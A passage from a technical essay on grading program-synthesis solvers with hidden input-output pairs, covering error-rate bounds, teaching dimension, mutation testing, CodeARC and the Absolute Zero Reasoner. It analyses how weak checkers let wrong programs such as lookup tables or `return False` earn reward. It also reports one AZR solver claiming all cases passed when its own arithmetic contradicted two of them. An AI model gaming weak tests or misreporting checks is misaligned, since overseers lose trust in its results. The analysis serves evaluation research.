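*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found something similar with even fewer tests. GPT-5 wrote one to five tests for checking formal specifications, which are logical statements of what a system must do. With five tests, an average of 6.43% of the wrong specifications went undetected. Passing five randomly drawn tests does not guarantee a rate anywhere near that low. But GPT-5 had varied the scenarios it tested, and the rate also depends on how badly wrong the specifications are.

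Later work on harder programming problems has found more reversals. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, submitted model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests rejected 20% of them on medium problems and 40% on hard ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OJBench*, used 232 programming contest problems with about 32 tests each, and found that every model's score fell as they added tests. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) had models write conditions that a function's output must satisfy. Its handwritten tests together ran every branch of the code, but automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that the handwritten ones had accepted.

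Another experiment by Ma and colleagues is the closest to the test bound, because it used random inputs and counted how many wrong programs those inputs caught. The programs were real contest submissions, with about 41 wrong ones for each of 270 problems. Twenty random tests caught 77.84% of the wrong submissions, and fifty caught 81.07%. The share of problems on which the tests caught every wrong submission rose only from 12.36% to 16.72%.

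This improvement is far smaller than the simplest version of the bound predicts. If all the wrong programs had the same error rate, the tests were independent, and twenty tests caught 78% of the wrong programs, fifty would catch about 98%. Ma and colleagues attribute the flattening to correlation between random tests, which tend to detect the same errors.

The figures could also be explained by differences in error rate among the wrong programs, since those with high rates fail early. Another thirty tests caught about 15% of the programs that survived the first twenty, as expected from independent tests if the survivors had an error rate of about 0.5%. The error rate of `by_four` is 0.75%. Some submissions in the study's dataset were wrong only because they were too slow, which small inputs will never reveal, however many the grader draws. The published rates do not show which explanation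 is right. If the survivors merely have low error rates, more random tests will keep catching them slowly, but if the tests are strongly correlated, they will soon stop catching anything new.

These results may understate the problem for program induction, where the solver has no task description. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared synthesizers with and without a description by cutting the number of visible pairs from 200 to 50. With only the examples, GPT-4o and PushGP, a system that evolves programs, solved fewer tasks after the cut. Synthesizers that also had a description solved as many as before.

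In CodeARC, a benchmark of true induction, 42% of o3-mini's programs were overturned, three times the share in GPT-4's HumanEval results. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and because o3-mini could write its programs to fit the ten visible pairs. Some of those programs would have failed on ten hidden pairs.

### Inputs that are not independent draws

The bound assumes that the hidden pairs are drawn independently and that real inputs come from the same distribution. The first assumption can fail if a grader generates a thousand variations on a few ideas, and the second can fail if a spreadsheet user's names all come from one office. How much of the bound still holds depends on which assumption fails.

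The hidden inputs may be related to one another. In EvalPlus, up to a thousand inputs per task descended from about 30 that ChatGPT wrote, and if those 30 neglect some kind of input, many of the descendants probably do too. Ma and colleagues offer a rough correction, adapted from survey sampling, in which h related tests count as

h / (1 + (h − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the average correlation between one test detecting an error and another doing so. With ρ = 0.05, 300 tests are worth about 19, and no number of tests is worth more than 20. The limit on e after 300 clean passes then rises from 1% to about 15%. This is only an approximation, and the grader will seldom know ρ, because it depends on the mistakes in the submitted program as well as on the tests.

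If the inputs were not drawn at random, the grader can still choose randomly among them. Suppose someone has collected 1,000 pairs from a real spreadsheet in no particular way. The solver sees a few, and the grader tests the program on 60 picked at random from the rest. A program that passes all 60 is, at 95% confidence, wrong on fewer than about 5% of the pairs the solver did not see. This guarantee requires no assumption about where the spreadsheet came from, but it covers only that collection, not next month's data.

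The inputs a program faces in use may also be distributed differently from those in the test. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most k times the error rate on μ. For someone who needs only the years 2001 to 2099, each year is about four times as likely as in a draw from all 400, so a limit of 1% becomes about 4%. For someone who needs only the four century years, k is 100 and the limit becomes 100%, which is useless, as happens with `by_four`.

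When the hidden inputs are picked by hand, there is no random draw to support a confidence level, so a pass shows only that the program is right on those inputs. A failure still proves that the program differs from the reference, however the input was chosen. Hand-picked inputs can be much more effective than random ones at exposing errors, as the year 2100 is for `by_four`.

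## Choosing hidden inputs that tell programs apart

Choosing inputs by hand helps most when a wrong program errs only on rare inputs, and rounding is an extreme case. Two common rules round a number to the nearest integer but treat ties differently. One rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The other, which Python's built-in `round` uses, rounds halves to the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2. Both round 3.5 to 4. They disagree only at 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on, and at their negatives.

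A real number drawn uniformly from an interval has probability zero of being one of these inputs, so random hidden pairs will never expose a solver that wrote the wrong rule. If the inputs have a fixed number of decimals, random pairs will eventually expose it, but slowly.

| Decimals in the input | Share of inputs on which the rules differ | Random pairs for a 95% chance of catching the wrong rule |
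|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |

A single pair with input 2.5 catches the wrong rule in every row, but the grader has to know which mistake to look for. A third rule, which always rounds halves up, also sends 2.5 to 3, so this pair can't distinguish it from rounding away from zero. An input of −2.5 can, because rounding up gives −2 and rounding away from zero gives −3.

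### Teaching dimension

Learning theory has a measure of how few well-chosen pairs can be enough. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a teacher who knows the target and picks the examples. A teaching sequence for a target c in a class C is a set of input–output pairs that c fits and no other member of C does. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for its hardest target:

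TD(C) = max over c in C of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c.

Teaching dimension is defined for yes/no functions, but the definition also works for functions with other outputs. The three rounding rules form a class of teaching dimension 1, because one input is enough to tell each rule from the other two. Which input does this depends on the target rule. The input 2.5 singles out rounding to even, −2.5 singles out rounding away from zero, and −3.5 singles out rounding up.

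Goldman and Kearns require the pairs to work for every learner that returns a consistent member of the class. Otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of inputs identifies the target. The requirement also suits a grader, who does not know which wrong program the solver will submit and so has to exclude all of them. A grader usually has one reference program and so needs only as many pairs as that program's shortest teaching sequence contains, which can be much smaller than the teaching dimension of the class.

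Two pairs are enough to identify any rule of the form "true if x is at least t" on the integers from 1 to n, however large n is. The pairs for t − 1 (false) and t (true) exclude every other threshold. If n is 1,000, a rule whose threshold is one too high errs on a single input, and a grader drawing inputs at random with replacement needs 2,995 pairs to detect the error with 95% probability. A learner that can ask for the output on any input can halve the range with each question, so it needs about ten questions. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes the same comparison for a threshold on a line, where the error shrinks roughly as 1/k with k random examples and as 1/2^k with k questions, while a teacher needs two examples.

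Other classes are as hard to teach as possible. One example consists of `gregorian` and 400 altered copies of it, each wrong on a different year. A pair for 2231 excludes only the copy that is wrong on 2231, so singling out `gregorian` takes a pair for each of the 400 years. Goldman and Kearns give a general version, in which the target needs |C| − 1 pairs. No class can need more, because one distinguishing input for each alternative is always enough.

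The VC dimension of that class is only 1, so it is very easy to PAC-learn. Each altered copy is wrong on just 0.25% of years, and a grader who tolerates an error rate of 1% would accept any of them. The teaching dimension is large because the examples must identify the target exactly. Goldman and Kearns mention a compromise, suggested by Romanik and Smith's work on testing geometric objects, in which the examples need only rule out alternatives that are not close to the target.

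Python allows altered copies like these for every input, so when the input space is unbounded, neither visible nor hidden pairs can single out one Python program. Hidden inputs can exclude only a limited class of alternatives, and the grader has to choose that class.

### When a test set is adequate

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied this question for software testing in *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing* (1982). They considered a program together with a neighbourhood of alternatives. A test set is adequate relative to the neighbourhood if every incorrect program in the neighbourhood fails at least one test. For the grader, such a set serves the same purpose as a teaching sequence, except that the neighbourhood may contain several versions of the correct program.

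Any finite neighbourhood has a finite adequate test set, with at most one input per incorrect program. Finding such a set is harder, and Budd and Angluin related the problem to deciding whether two programs are equivalent. If a procedure could always produce an adequate set for a reference program and one alternative, running both programs on that set would decide whether they are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general.

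Elaine Weyuker proposed a criterion that needs no list of alternative programs. In *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference* (1983), test data is adequate if it suffices to infer a program equivalent to the one under test. A grader can apply this criterion by giving all the pairs, visible and hidden, to a synthesizer and checking whether it returns a program equivalent to the reference. If the returned program computes a different function, it is a wrong answer that the pairs would fail to catch.

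The result depends on the synthesizer. One that encodes the calendar rule can return `gregorian` from the four visible pairs. Those pairs then look adequate, although `by_four` also fits them. Budd and Angluin's criterion avoids this problem but depends on which alternatives are in the neighbourhood. The practical methods below differ mainly in where they get those alternatives.

### Searching for an input on which two programs differ

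One source is the set of programs that fit the pairs so far. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, build programs without loops from a given set of components, using a constraint solver. An oracle supplies the right output for any input. The search for distinguishing inputs works as follows:

1. The solver finds a program P that fits every pair so far.
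2. It then looks for a second fitting program Q together with an input x on which P and Q return different outputs.
3. If it finds them, the oracle supplies the output for x, and the new pair excludes P, Q or both. The procedure returns to step 1.
4. If there is no such Q, every remaining program in the search space computes the same function, and the procedure returns P.

A bit-manipulation task from lecture slides by Seshia, who co-wrote that paper, shows how this works. The target program turns off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so 11010 becomes 11000 and 10110 becomes 10000. A simpler program that turns off only the rightmost 1 also changes 11010 to 11000, so that pair can't distinguish the two programs. But it changes 10110 to 10100, which doesn't match the oracle's output of 10000, so the second pair rules it out.

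The procedure uses only the reference program's outputs on chosen inputs, not its code. Jha and colleagues also apply it to deobfuscating malware, whose code can be run but is hard to read. If the search space does not contain the target, the last surviving program may be wrong.

No constraint solver can search all of Python this way. Chan and Cotterell instead sample about 110 candidate programs per problem from a language model and weight them by their probabilities. They choose the input whose output is hardest to predict from the candidates. If candidates with half the total weight produce one output and the rest produce another, learning the correct output gives one bit of information, while an input on which all candidates agree gives none.

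They prove a limit on the number of such questions. Let p be the prior probability of the group of programs that match the target on a fixed sample of inputs, with p at most 1/2, and suppose every answer gives at least γ bits of information. The procedure stops after at most (1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)) + 1 questions, rounded down. With p = 1/1,000 and γ = 0.7, the limit is 13. The error rate e does not appear in the formula, whereas the number of random pairs needed grows as 1/e.

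In the experiments, each chosen input provided at least 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for inputs picked at random or for diversity. The method finished in fewer rounds than the alternatives, but its final programs were not measurably more accurate. Between 34% and 63% of runs ended on a wrong program, partly because the sample of candidates did not always include the right one. An input chosen to separate the candidates in the sample may not rule out a wrong program outside it.

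Asking fewer questions matters when a person has to answer each one. A grader who has the reference program can run it thousands of times with little compute. Distinguishing inputs are useful to such a grader because they cover cases like 2.5, which random drawing may never reach.

### Counterexamples to successive answers

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) compares candidates with the specification rather than with each other. A synthesizer proposes a program that fits the current examples. A checker looks for an input on which that program is wrong, and that input and its correct output become a new example. The loop ends when the checker finds no such input. Lecture slides by Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) illustrate this with a function that returns the largest element of a list. Their checker searches for a list on which the candidate breaks a logical specification,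 then adjusts the result to get the correct output. If a reference program is available, running it on the list gives the correct output directly.

On the leap-year task, a synthesizer might first propose `table`. The checker returns 2028, and the synthesizer moves on to `by_four`. The checker then returns 2100, and the next candidate rejects every century year. That candidate fails on 2400, and the fourth is `gregorian`. The grader can keep 2028, 2100 and 2400 as hidden inputs for later solvers, since each exposes a mistake that one of these candidates made.

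However, the inputs collected depend on which candidate programs the synthesizer tries. If it happened to jump from `table` straight to `gregorian`, the grader would have only 2028, and `by_four` would pass. *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (Pu, Miranda and colleagues, 2018) identifies this weakness in CEGIS, which can reach a correct program by luck before its examples have excluded the wrong ones.

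### Mutating the reference program

A grader can also generate wrong programs. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the reference program, each with one small change, and the grader keeps inputs on which the copies return a wrong output. The table shows some mutants of `gregorian`.

| Change | Four visible pairs | Years on which the mutant errs |
|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | fails | all 303 common years |
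| 100 becomes 99 | passes | 2100, 2200, 2300, 2376 |
| `year % 400 == 0` becomes `year % 400 != 0` | passes | 2100, 2200, 2300, 2400 |
| 400 becomes 401 | passes | 2400 |
| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `year % 100 > 0` | passes | none |

The visible pairs already exclude the first mutant, so it doesn't help in choosing hidden inputs. Catching the next three takes only two hidden inputs, 2100 and 2400. These also catch `by_four`, which fails on 2100, and `table`, which fails on 2400. A grader drawing at random would need 1,197 pairs for a 95% chance of catching the mutant with 401.

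The last mutant is equivalent to the reference because a remainder after division by 100 is never negative, so no input can tell them apart. When a mutant survives every test, the grader doesn't know whether it is equivalent or the tests are too weak, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all.

Mutants resemble partial rules more than lookup tables. A solver may also use a different method from the reference and make mistakes that no small edit to the reference would produce. It therefore makes sense to add some lookup-table programs to the mutants, along with wrong programs that earlier solvers submitted, much as Liu and colleagues did when they reduced the EvalPlus test set.

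### Greedy choice of representative examples

Once the grader has a set of wrong programs and a pool of possible inputs, finding the fewest inputs that together expose every wrong program is a set-cover problem, in which each input covers the programs it exposes. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding a shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to this problem, which is computationally hard. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, in which the grader picks the input that exposes the most wrong programs, discards those programs, and repeats.

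Pu and colleagues analyse this shortcut for examples whose outputs are already known. They call a subset representative if every program in the language that fits it also fits the full dataset. Their aim was to speed up a constraint solver that slows down with too many examples, but a grader would want the same property in a set of hidden pairs. If the full dataset excludes P programs and the smallest representative subset has k examples, the greedy subset has fewer than

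ln P / (ln k − ln(k − 1)),

which is roughly k ln P. With a million programs and k = 20, that is fewer than 270.

Counting the surviving programs is usually impractical, so Pu and colleagues train a neural network to predict the output of each unchosen example from those already chosen. They next add to the subset the example whose output the network rates least probable. If all programs are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an output is the share of surviving programs that produce it, so the example with the least probable output excludes the most programs, though the network only approximates this probability.

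They tested the method on orderings of ten elements, where each example states which of two elements comes first. For this task, the smallest representative subset can be computed exactly. Across 500 datasets, the method's subsets were about twice the minimum size and were representative 85% of the time. Random subsets containing 80% of the data were representative only 30% of the time, and subsets found by CEGIS never were. Random selection does badly because comparisons between neighbours in the order matter most. Swapping two adjacent elements in a complete order changes no other comparison, so only an example that compares them directly can show which comes first.

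A second task was to recover a drawing program from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, where each pixel is an input–output pair. In the paper's illustration, the method selected about 15% of the pixels. CEGIS did unexpectedly well when it always took the topmost, leftmost wrong pixel as its counterexample, and took longer when it picked wrong pixels at random or in an arbitrary fixed order. Pu and colleagues suggest that the topmost, leftmost wrong pixels tended to lie on the edges of shapes. Pixels on an edge, like inputs near a threshold, carry most of the information about the program.

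### CodeARC

CodeARC, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, uses the submitted program to choose its test inputs. It contains 1,114 Python functions. Of these, 905 come from APPS, whose problems resemble those in programming contests, and the rest come from two simpler collections, MBPP+ (131) and HumanEval+ (78). Wei and colleagues kept the code, removed the written descriptions, and had GPT-4o write ten varied inputs for each function. They then ran each function on its inputs to get the outputs.

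The solver starts with those ten pairs and may ask for the function's output on inputs of its choice, up to 30 pairs in total. It may also submit a program to a testing oracle twice. The oracle has access to both the submission and the reference, and it uses two tools to search for an input on which their outputs differ. Pynguin generates unit tests automatically, and Mokav uses a language model to write inputs that might make two programs differ. If the first submission fails, the solver receives the input that caused the failure and can revise its program. A task counts as solved if the final program passes.

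Wei and colleagues designed this as an alternative to Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis's protocol, which shows the solver ten fixed pairs and then runs its program on held-out tests. They object that ten pairs may not determine a complicated function, that held-out tests may miss subtle differences, and that a solver with a wrong answer gets no feedback. The second objection is about the quality of the grading, while the other two are about how much help the solver should get.

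Their main evidence, the fall from 67.6% to 38.9% when the oracle checked o3-mini's first programs, concerns the first objection. The experiment included no ordinary held-out tests, so it does not measure how many wrong programs would have passed them. A fair comparison would check the same programs against both a random hidden set and the oracle.

The uniqueness function suggests that the oracle can find inputs that expose errors the model's own queries miss. Before writing its program, the model asked for ten more outputs, on lists containing negative numbers, tuples, booleans, empty strings and `None`, but never on a list containing another list. The oracle found such an input, which exposed the missing type error. A random generator of ordinary lists could easily have missed that input too.

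Feedback from the oracle also helped solvers more than extra pairs did. With only the initial ten pairs and one chance to revise, o3-mini solved 51.3% of problems, 12 points above its first answers, though part of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt. Letting it choose 20 more pairs raised the figure to 56.1%. Choosing informative inputs was also hard to teach. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on examples in which GPT-4o could see the hidden function and explained its choice of inputs, but it improved only from 13.7% to 15.0% with neutral function names.

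The following scores are from 2025 and use neutral function names.

| Model | Problems solved | Average pairs seen |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 29.3 |

Chan and Cotterell published newer results in 2026, but only for six small open models. The best result was 41.5%, for Qwen2.5-32B with their method of choosing inputs, against 29.9% when the same model chose its own inputs. Neither set of results covers the leading models of 2026, so the 52.7% is not an estimate of what current systems can do.

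### What targeted inputs cost

The oracle requires a reference program that can be run on new inputs, and mutation also requires the program's source code. A grader who has only a column of finished spreadsheet cells has neither. They can still choose among existing pairs, as Pu and colleagues do, but they cannot get the right output for a new input.

No oracle catches every difference, so a pass means only that a particular search found none, and the score depends partly on how strong that search was. Chan and Cotterell had Qwen2.5-32B write Mokav's test inputs for every model they evaluated, so that the accuracies would be comparable. With a better test writer, Mokav might have rejected more programs. An oracle that tailors its inputs to each submission may also search more effectively against some programs than others, whereas a fixed hidden set tests every solver on the same inputs.

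A targeted search can also reject programs for errors that hardly matter in use. Chan and Cotterell point out that a differential tester may find a counterexample that their input distribution would rarely produce. Such a counterexample should count against the program if the goal is equality, but a grader who wants only a low error rate may still accept a program like `by_four`.

Passing the chosen inputs also doesn't put an upper bound on a program's error rate, since the program can be right on all four century years and wrong on most other years.

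### Mixing random and targeted pairs

A grader can get both kinds of evidence by drawing some hidden inputs at random and choosing others deliberately. The limit on the error rate remains valid when chosen pairs are added. A program with an error rate above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 random pairs, and having to pass more pairs cannot raise that chance. The chosen pairs catch every mistake they were meant to catch, however rare it is. The next table applies this to the leap-year task, with 60 random years and the two chosen years 2100 and 2400.

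| Program | Chance of passing 60 random pairs | Passes 2100 and 2400 | Chance of passing all 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `table` | 1 in 12 million | no | 0 |
| `by_four` | 64% | no | 0 |
| Rejects every century year | 86% | no | 0 |
| Wrong on every year from 2141 to 2180 | 0.2% | yes | 0.2% |
| Wrong only on 2231 | 86% | yes | 86% |

The fourth program would pass the two targeted pairs but almost always fail at least one random pair. Neither method is likely to catch the last program, which has a rare error that nobody anticipated.

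Mixing targeted pairs with random ones raises the limit on the error rate only slightly, even when the grader can use only a few pairs. With 20 random pairs, the 95% limit on the error rate of a program that passes them all is 13.9%. Replacing two of them with targeted pairs raises the limit to 15.3%, but the grader is then certain to catch `by_four` and any program that rejects every century year.

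The grader should record results on the random pairs and the chosen inputs separately. Only the random pairs can be used to estimate the error rate, because the chosen inputs deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. A program that passes all 60 random pairs but fails on the year 2100 is probably a partial rule with a low error rate, and a single score of 61 out of 62 would not show that it gets century years wrong.

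## How the Absolute Zero Reasoner splits its examples

In some training systems, a language model writes the hidden inputs itself. One example is the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025. A single model sets coding tasks as the proposer and answers them as the solver, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. A Python executor runs the programs and checks the answers. The main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant, both with about 7 billion parameters.

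In a deduction task, the solver predicts a program's output from its input. In an abduction task, it finds an input that gives a stated output. In an induction task, it writes the program from input–output pairs, and only this task uses hidden pairs.

### One induction task from start to finish

1. The system draws a program from those the model wrote earlier for deduction and abduction tasks. This is the reference program.
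2. The proposer reads the program and writes N inputs for it, along with a message to the solver.
3. The executor runs the program on each input and records the output. If any input causes an error, the system discards the whole task.
4. The executor runs the program a second time on each input. If an output changes, the system discards the task.
5. The solver receives the message and the first half of the pairs, in the order in which the proposer wrote the inputs.
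6. The grader runs the solver's program on all N inputs. The reward is 1 if every output is right and −0.5 if any is wrong. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Zhao and colleagues ask the proposer for inputs that cover the program's whole input space and produce diverse outputs. The checks in steps 3 and 4 don't enforce this, or even require the inputs to differ from each other. If a hidden input repeated a visible one, a lookup table would get it right. They tell the proposer that a test subject will receive some of the pairs, but not which ones. They tell the solver that there are hidden pairs and that its program must get those right too.

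Because of step 3, a crash can never be the right output, as it could in CodeARC.

Step 4 exists because a program with random outputs has no single right answer. The check runs the program just twice on each input, but a program that tosses a fair coin on every call would pass on ten inputs only about once in a thousand attempts. The system also bans modules such as `random` and `time`. Python may order a set of strings differently from one session to the next, but the printed check makes both calls in the same session. It would therefore miss a program whose output depends on that order, and a correct answer could later fail unless the executor fixes the order. The paper's pseudocode lists only the check for errors at this point, though the text applies all the checks. The difference probably matters little, since every stored program has already passed the two-run check on another input.

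The comparison in step 6 uses Python's ordinary equality, under which 1 equals both 1.0 and `True`. A program that returns the wrong type can therefore pass.

### A task with ten pairs

N appears to be 10. The published prompt has a placeholder where N should be, and the paper's list of training settings omits it. However, Zhao and colleagues print one proposal with ten inputs, captioned as five visible pairs and five hidden ones. Their solver example also has five visible pairs.

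The reference program in the printed proposal takes a list of numbers from 0 to 4. It replaces 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 0, leaves 4 unchanged, and returns the sum. The next table compares its outputs with those of three wrong programs. One is a lookup table that returns 0 by default, another counts a repeated number only once, and the third swaps the values for 3 and 4.

| | Input | Right output | Lookup table | Repeats counted once | 3 and 4 swapped |
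|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | [0] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Visible | [1, 2, 3] | 4 | 4 | 4 | **8** |
| Visible | [4, 1] | 7 | 7 | 7 | **3** |
| Visible | [2, 1, 0] | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Visible | [3, 0, 2, 4] | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden | [1, 1, 1] | 9 | **0** | **3** | 9 |
| Hidden | [2, 2, 0, 1] | 7 | **0** | **6** | 7 |
| Hidden | [3, 4, 2] | 5 | **0** | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] | 10 | **0** | 10 | 10 |
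| Hidden | [1, 2, 3, 0, 4] | 10 | **0** | 10 | 10 |

The lookup table fails all five hidden pairs, as intended. The program that counts repeats once also fails the hidden half. Its partial rule fits every visible pair because no visible list contains a repeated number.

The program with the swapped values passes every hidden pair because 3 and 4 always appear together in the hidden inputs, so swapping their values never changes the sum. Only the recheck of the visible half catches it. A solver that tests its code on the visible pairs would not submit this program, but one that works mainly from the message might submit something similar.

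The grader runs all ten pairs, so the split doesn't change whether a given program passes. It affects only which pairs the solver can fit its program to, so the order in which the proposer writes the inputs can decide whether a task is solvable. In this example, suppose the solver correctly guesses that each number has a fixed value and the output is the sum of those values. The first five pairs then determine all five values. The last five determine the values of 0, 1 and 2, but only the sum of the values of 3 and 4, which is 4. If the proposer had written the same inputs in reverse order, the solver would have had to guess the values of 3 and 4.

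Shuffling the pairs before the split would prevent the order in which they were written from having a systematic effect, though an unlucky shuffle could still produce an uninformative half. None of the alternatives in Zhao and colleagues' appendices changes the order of the pairs, their number or the share that the solver sees.

Some wrong programs pass all ten pairs. The reference program crashes on any number outside 0 to 4, but a program that ignores such numbers would still earn the full reward. A program that goes wrong only on lists of more than five numbers would too.

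### What five hidden passes establish

Even if the five hidden pairs were random, passing all of them would only bound the program's error rate at about 45%. But a model chose them, so passing shows only that the program is right on those five inputs.

A weak test does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because every false pass rewards a wrong program. With the published settings, the model gives 64 induction answers per step for 500 steps, a total of 32,000. If 1% were false passes, training would reward 320 wrong programs. The actual rate is unknown, since Zhao and colleagues don't report rerunning the accepted programs on further inputs.

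### The message to the solver

Zhao and colleagues include the message to give the solver some indication of which of the many functions that fit the examples is intended. The proposer may write it as a coding question or describe in words what the program does. It is instructed not to include the code, but the system places no constraints on the message when it validates the task.

How much the message helps the solver varies greatly. In the ten-pair task, the message adds almost nothing to the pairs. It explains that the function turns a list of integers into one integer and invites the solver to find the rule. In the paper's example of a solver at work, the message gives the whole rule, which is to sort the list, multiply the element at each index i by n − i (where n is the length of the list), and add up the results.

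The solver's response to that second message suggests that it relied more on the description than on the pairs. It first calculated the sum for [1, 2, 3, 4] as 10, although the visible output was 20, and flagged a possible error in the outputs. It then wrote the program from the description and checked it by hand, getting 13 for [1, 2, 2, 3] and 0 for [5], where the visible pairs have 17 and 5. It still reported a match and submitted the program, which is correct. According to the figure's caption, the model confirmed that every case passes, but the model's arithmetic contradicts two of the five cases.

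The visible pairs in that task would have been a poor basis for induction anyway, because three of the five inputs are the numbers 1 to 4 in different orders, all with output 20.

When a message states the rule, hidden pairs still check the program, since a solver that misreads the description can write a program that fails them. But a pass may then show only that the solver can translate a sentence into Python, which is the kind of task in HumanEval and requires little or no inference from examples. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many messages state the rule, so the success rate on AZR's induction tasks cannot be read as a measure of induction.

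The message could also reveal the hidden outputs. In the ten-pair task, the proposer worked out all ten outputs while choosing its inputs. If it had put the last five in the message, a lookup table would have passed the check. The paper describes no such case, and whether training encourages this depends on the proposer's reward.

Zhao and colleagues knew that the proposer could help the solver, and found that some help was useful for training. When they removed comments and explanatory notes from the proposed programs to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that such hints make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, so the solver can learn from them. They also found that global variables in the programs sometimes revealed the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, and they left them in. Both experiments mainly concern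 the other two task types, because the induction solver is never given the reference program. But the proposer can pass on similar hints through the message, and these can help training even if they make the task useless as a test.

### What the ablation measured

Zhao and colleagues retrained the 7B base model without some task types and compared the results on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

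| Tasks used in training | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, abduction and induction | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Without induction tasks, the overall score falls by 3.0 points, from 46.8 to 43.8. Most of this comes from mathematics, which falls by 5.1 points, while coding falls by 1.0. Each configuration has one score, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary. Some benchmarks are also small. AIME, which supplies two of the six mathematics tests, has 30 problems a year, so a single problem moves the mathematics average by about half a point.

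This comparison removes the whole induction task, including the visible pairs, the message and the practice in writing programs, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding half the pairs. Measuring that would require keeping the induction tasks and training one model with half the pairs hidden and another with all ten visible. Both versions would need a further run without the message, since storing answers is less useful to a solver that has the rule in words.

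Zhao and colleagues do not test induction on an outside benchmark. To track progress on AZR's own task types, they use three benchmarks that require predicting a program's input (abduction) or output (deduction). They also plot the induction reward during training, but the model creates the induction tasks itself, and those tasks change as it learns.

The claim that hidden pairs discourage if-else answers is plausible but untested in AZR. The best support comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of one model with different checkers. Only the copy with the weaker checker learned shortcuts. AZR provides indirect evidence, since its induction solver wrote programs that were on average slightly simpler than the reference programs, by 0.27 on a scale of how hard code is to follow. Long chains of if-else branches would have pushed the average the other way. However, the comparison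 appears to cover only programs that behave like the reference. It would also miss a lookup table stored in a Python dictionary, which has no branches and would score as simple.

### A small reproduction

Wingard describes how three people tried to reproduce AZR in about five days for a course's final project. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python functions with a single family from number theory, prime inversion congruence relations. Over 200 epochs, accuracy on a separate set of problems rose by about 10 percentage points. Wingard gives no separate result for induction.

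Most of that improvement can't have come from self-play. Until about step 180, the model's proposals were badly formatted, so the system gave the solver problems prepared in advance. When the model learned the format, accuracy on the separate problems dropped. Wingard suspects that a longer run would have reversed the drop.

With the narrower set of functions, hidden pairs also add very little as a check. If the functions are inverses modulo a prime p, as their name suggests, then for any pair (x, y), p divides xy − 1 and is larger than both x and y. Two different primes larger than x and y have a product greater than xy, so they cannot both divide xy − 1 unless it is 0. A solver that knows the family can therefore identify p exactly from any pair except (1, 1).

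Wingard raises another problem, which also affects the original results. Other researchers had just reported that Qwen models can improve even when trained with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether the answer is right. Because the AZR ablation used a Qwen model, a better benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the grader was accepting the right programs. An experiment on the split would need to include other models. Zhao and colleagues trained one, Llama 3.1 8B, whose overall score rose by 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen coding model of similar size. They attribute the smaller gain to a weaker starting model. They ran no ablations on Llama, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the induction tasks either.

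## When the model that sets the task also picks the inputs

AZR checks that the program runs on every proposed input and gives a repeatable output, but not that the inputs distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. For example, if the reference program tests whether a number is divisible by 7 and none of the inputs is a multiple of 7, a program that always returns False will match every output.

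```python
def f(n):
    return n % 7 == 0
```

The proposer sets the task of checking whether an integer is a multiple of 7 and writes ten inputs: 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000. The solver is given the first five. None of the ten is a multiple of 7, so the right output is always false. The program `return False` passes all ten pairs and earns the full reward, though it is wrong on one integer in seven.

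If the solver sees only the pairs, `return False` is also the sensible answer. If the message mentions divisibility by 7, a solver that ignores the message scores the same as one that follows it. Random inputs would not reliably prevent this, because ten integers drawn at random from a long range include no multiple of 7 about 21% of the time.

The example is invented, but Zhao and colleagues print a similar program from their Llama run. It returns true if a string begins with "code" and false otherwise, and the input in the printed deduction task is "cookie". Induction tasks reuse programs from deduction tasks, so this one could be used in an induction task, though the paper doesn't show one that uses it. Unless the proposer supplies a string that begins with "code", `return False` passes. Random strings of lower-case letters would rarely help, since only about one in 457,000 begins with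 "code".

### Near-duplicates and missing branches

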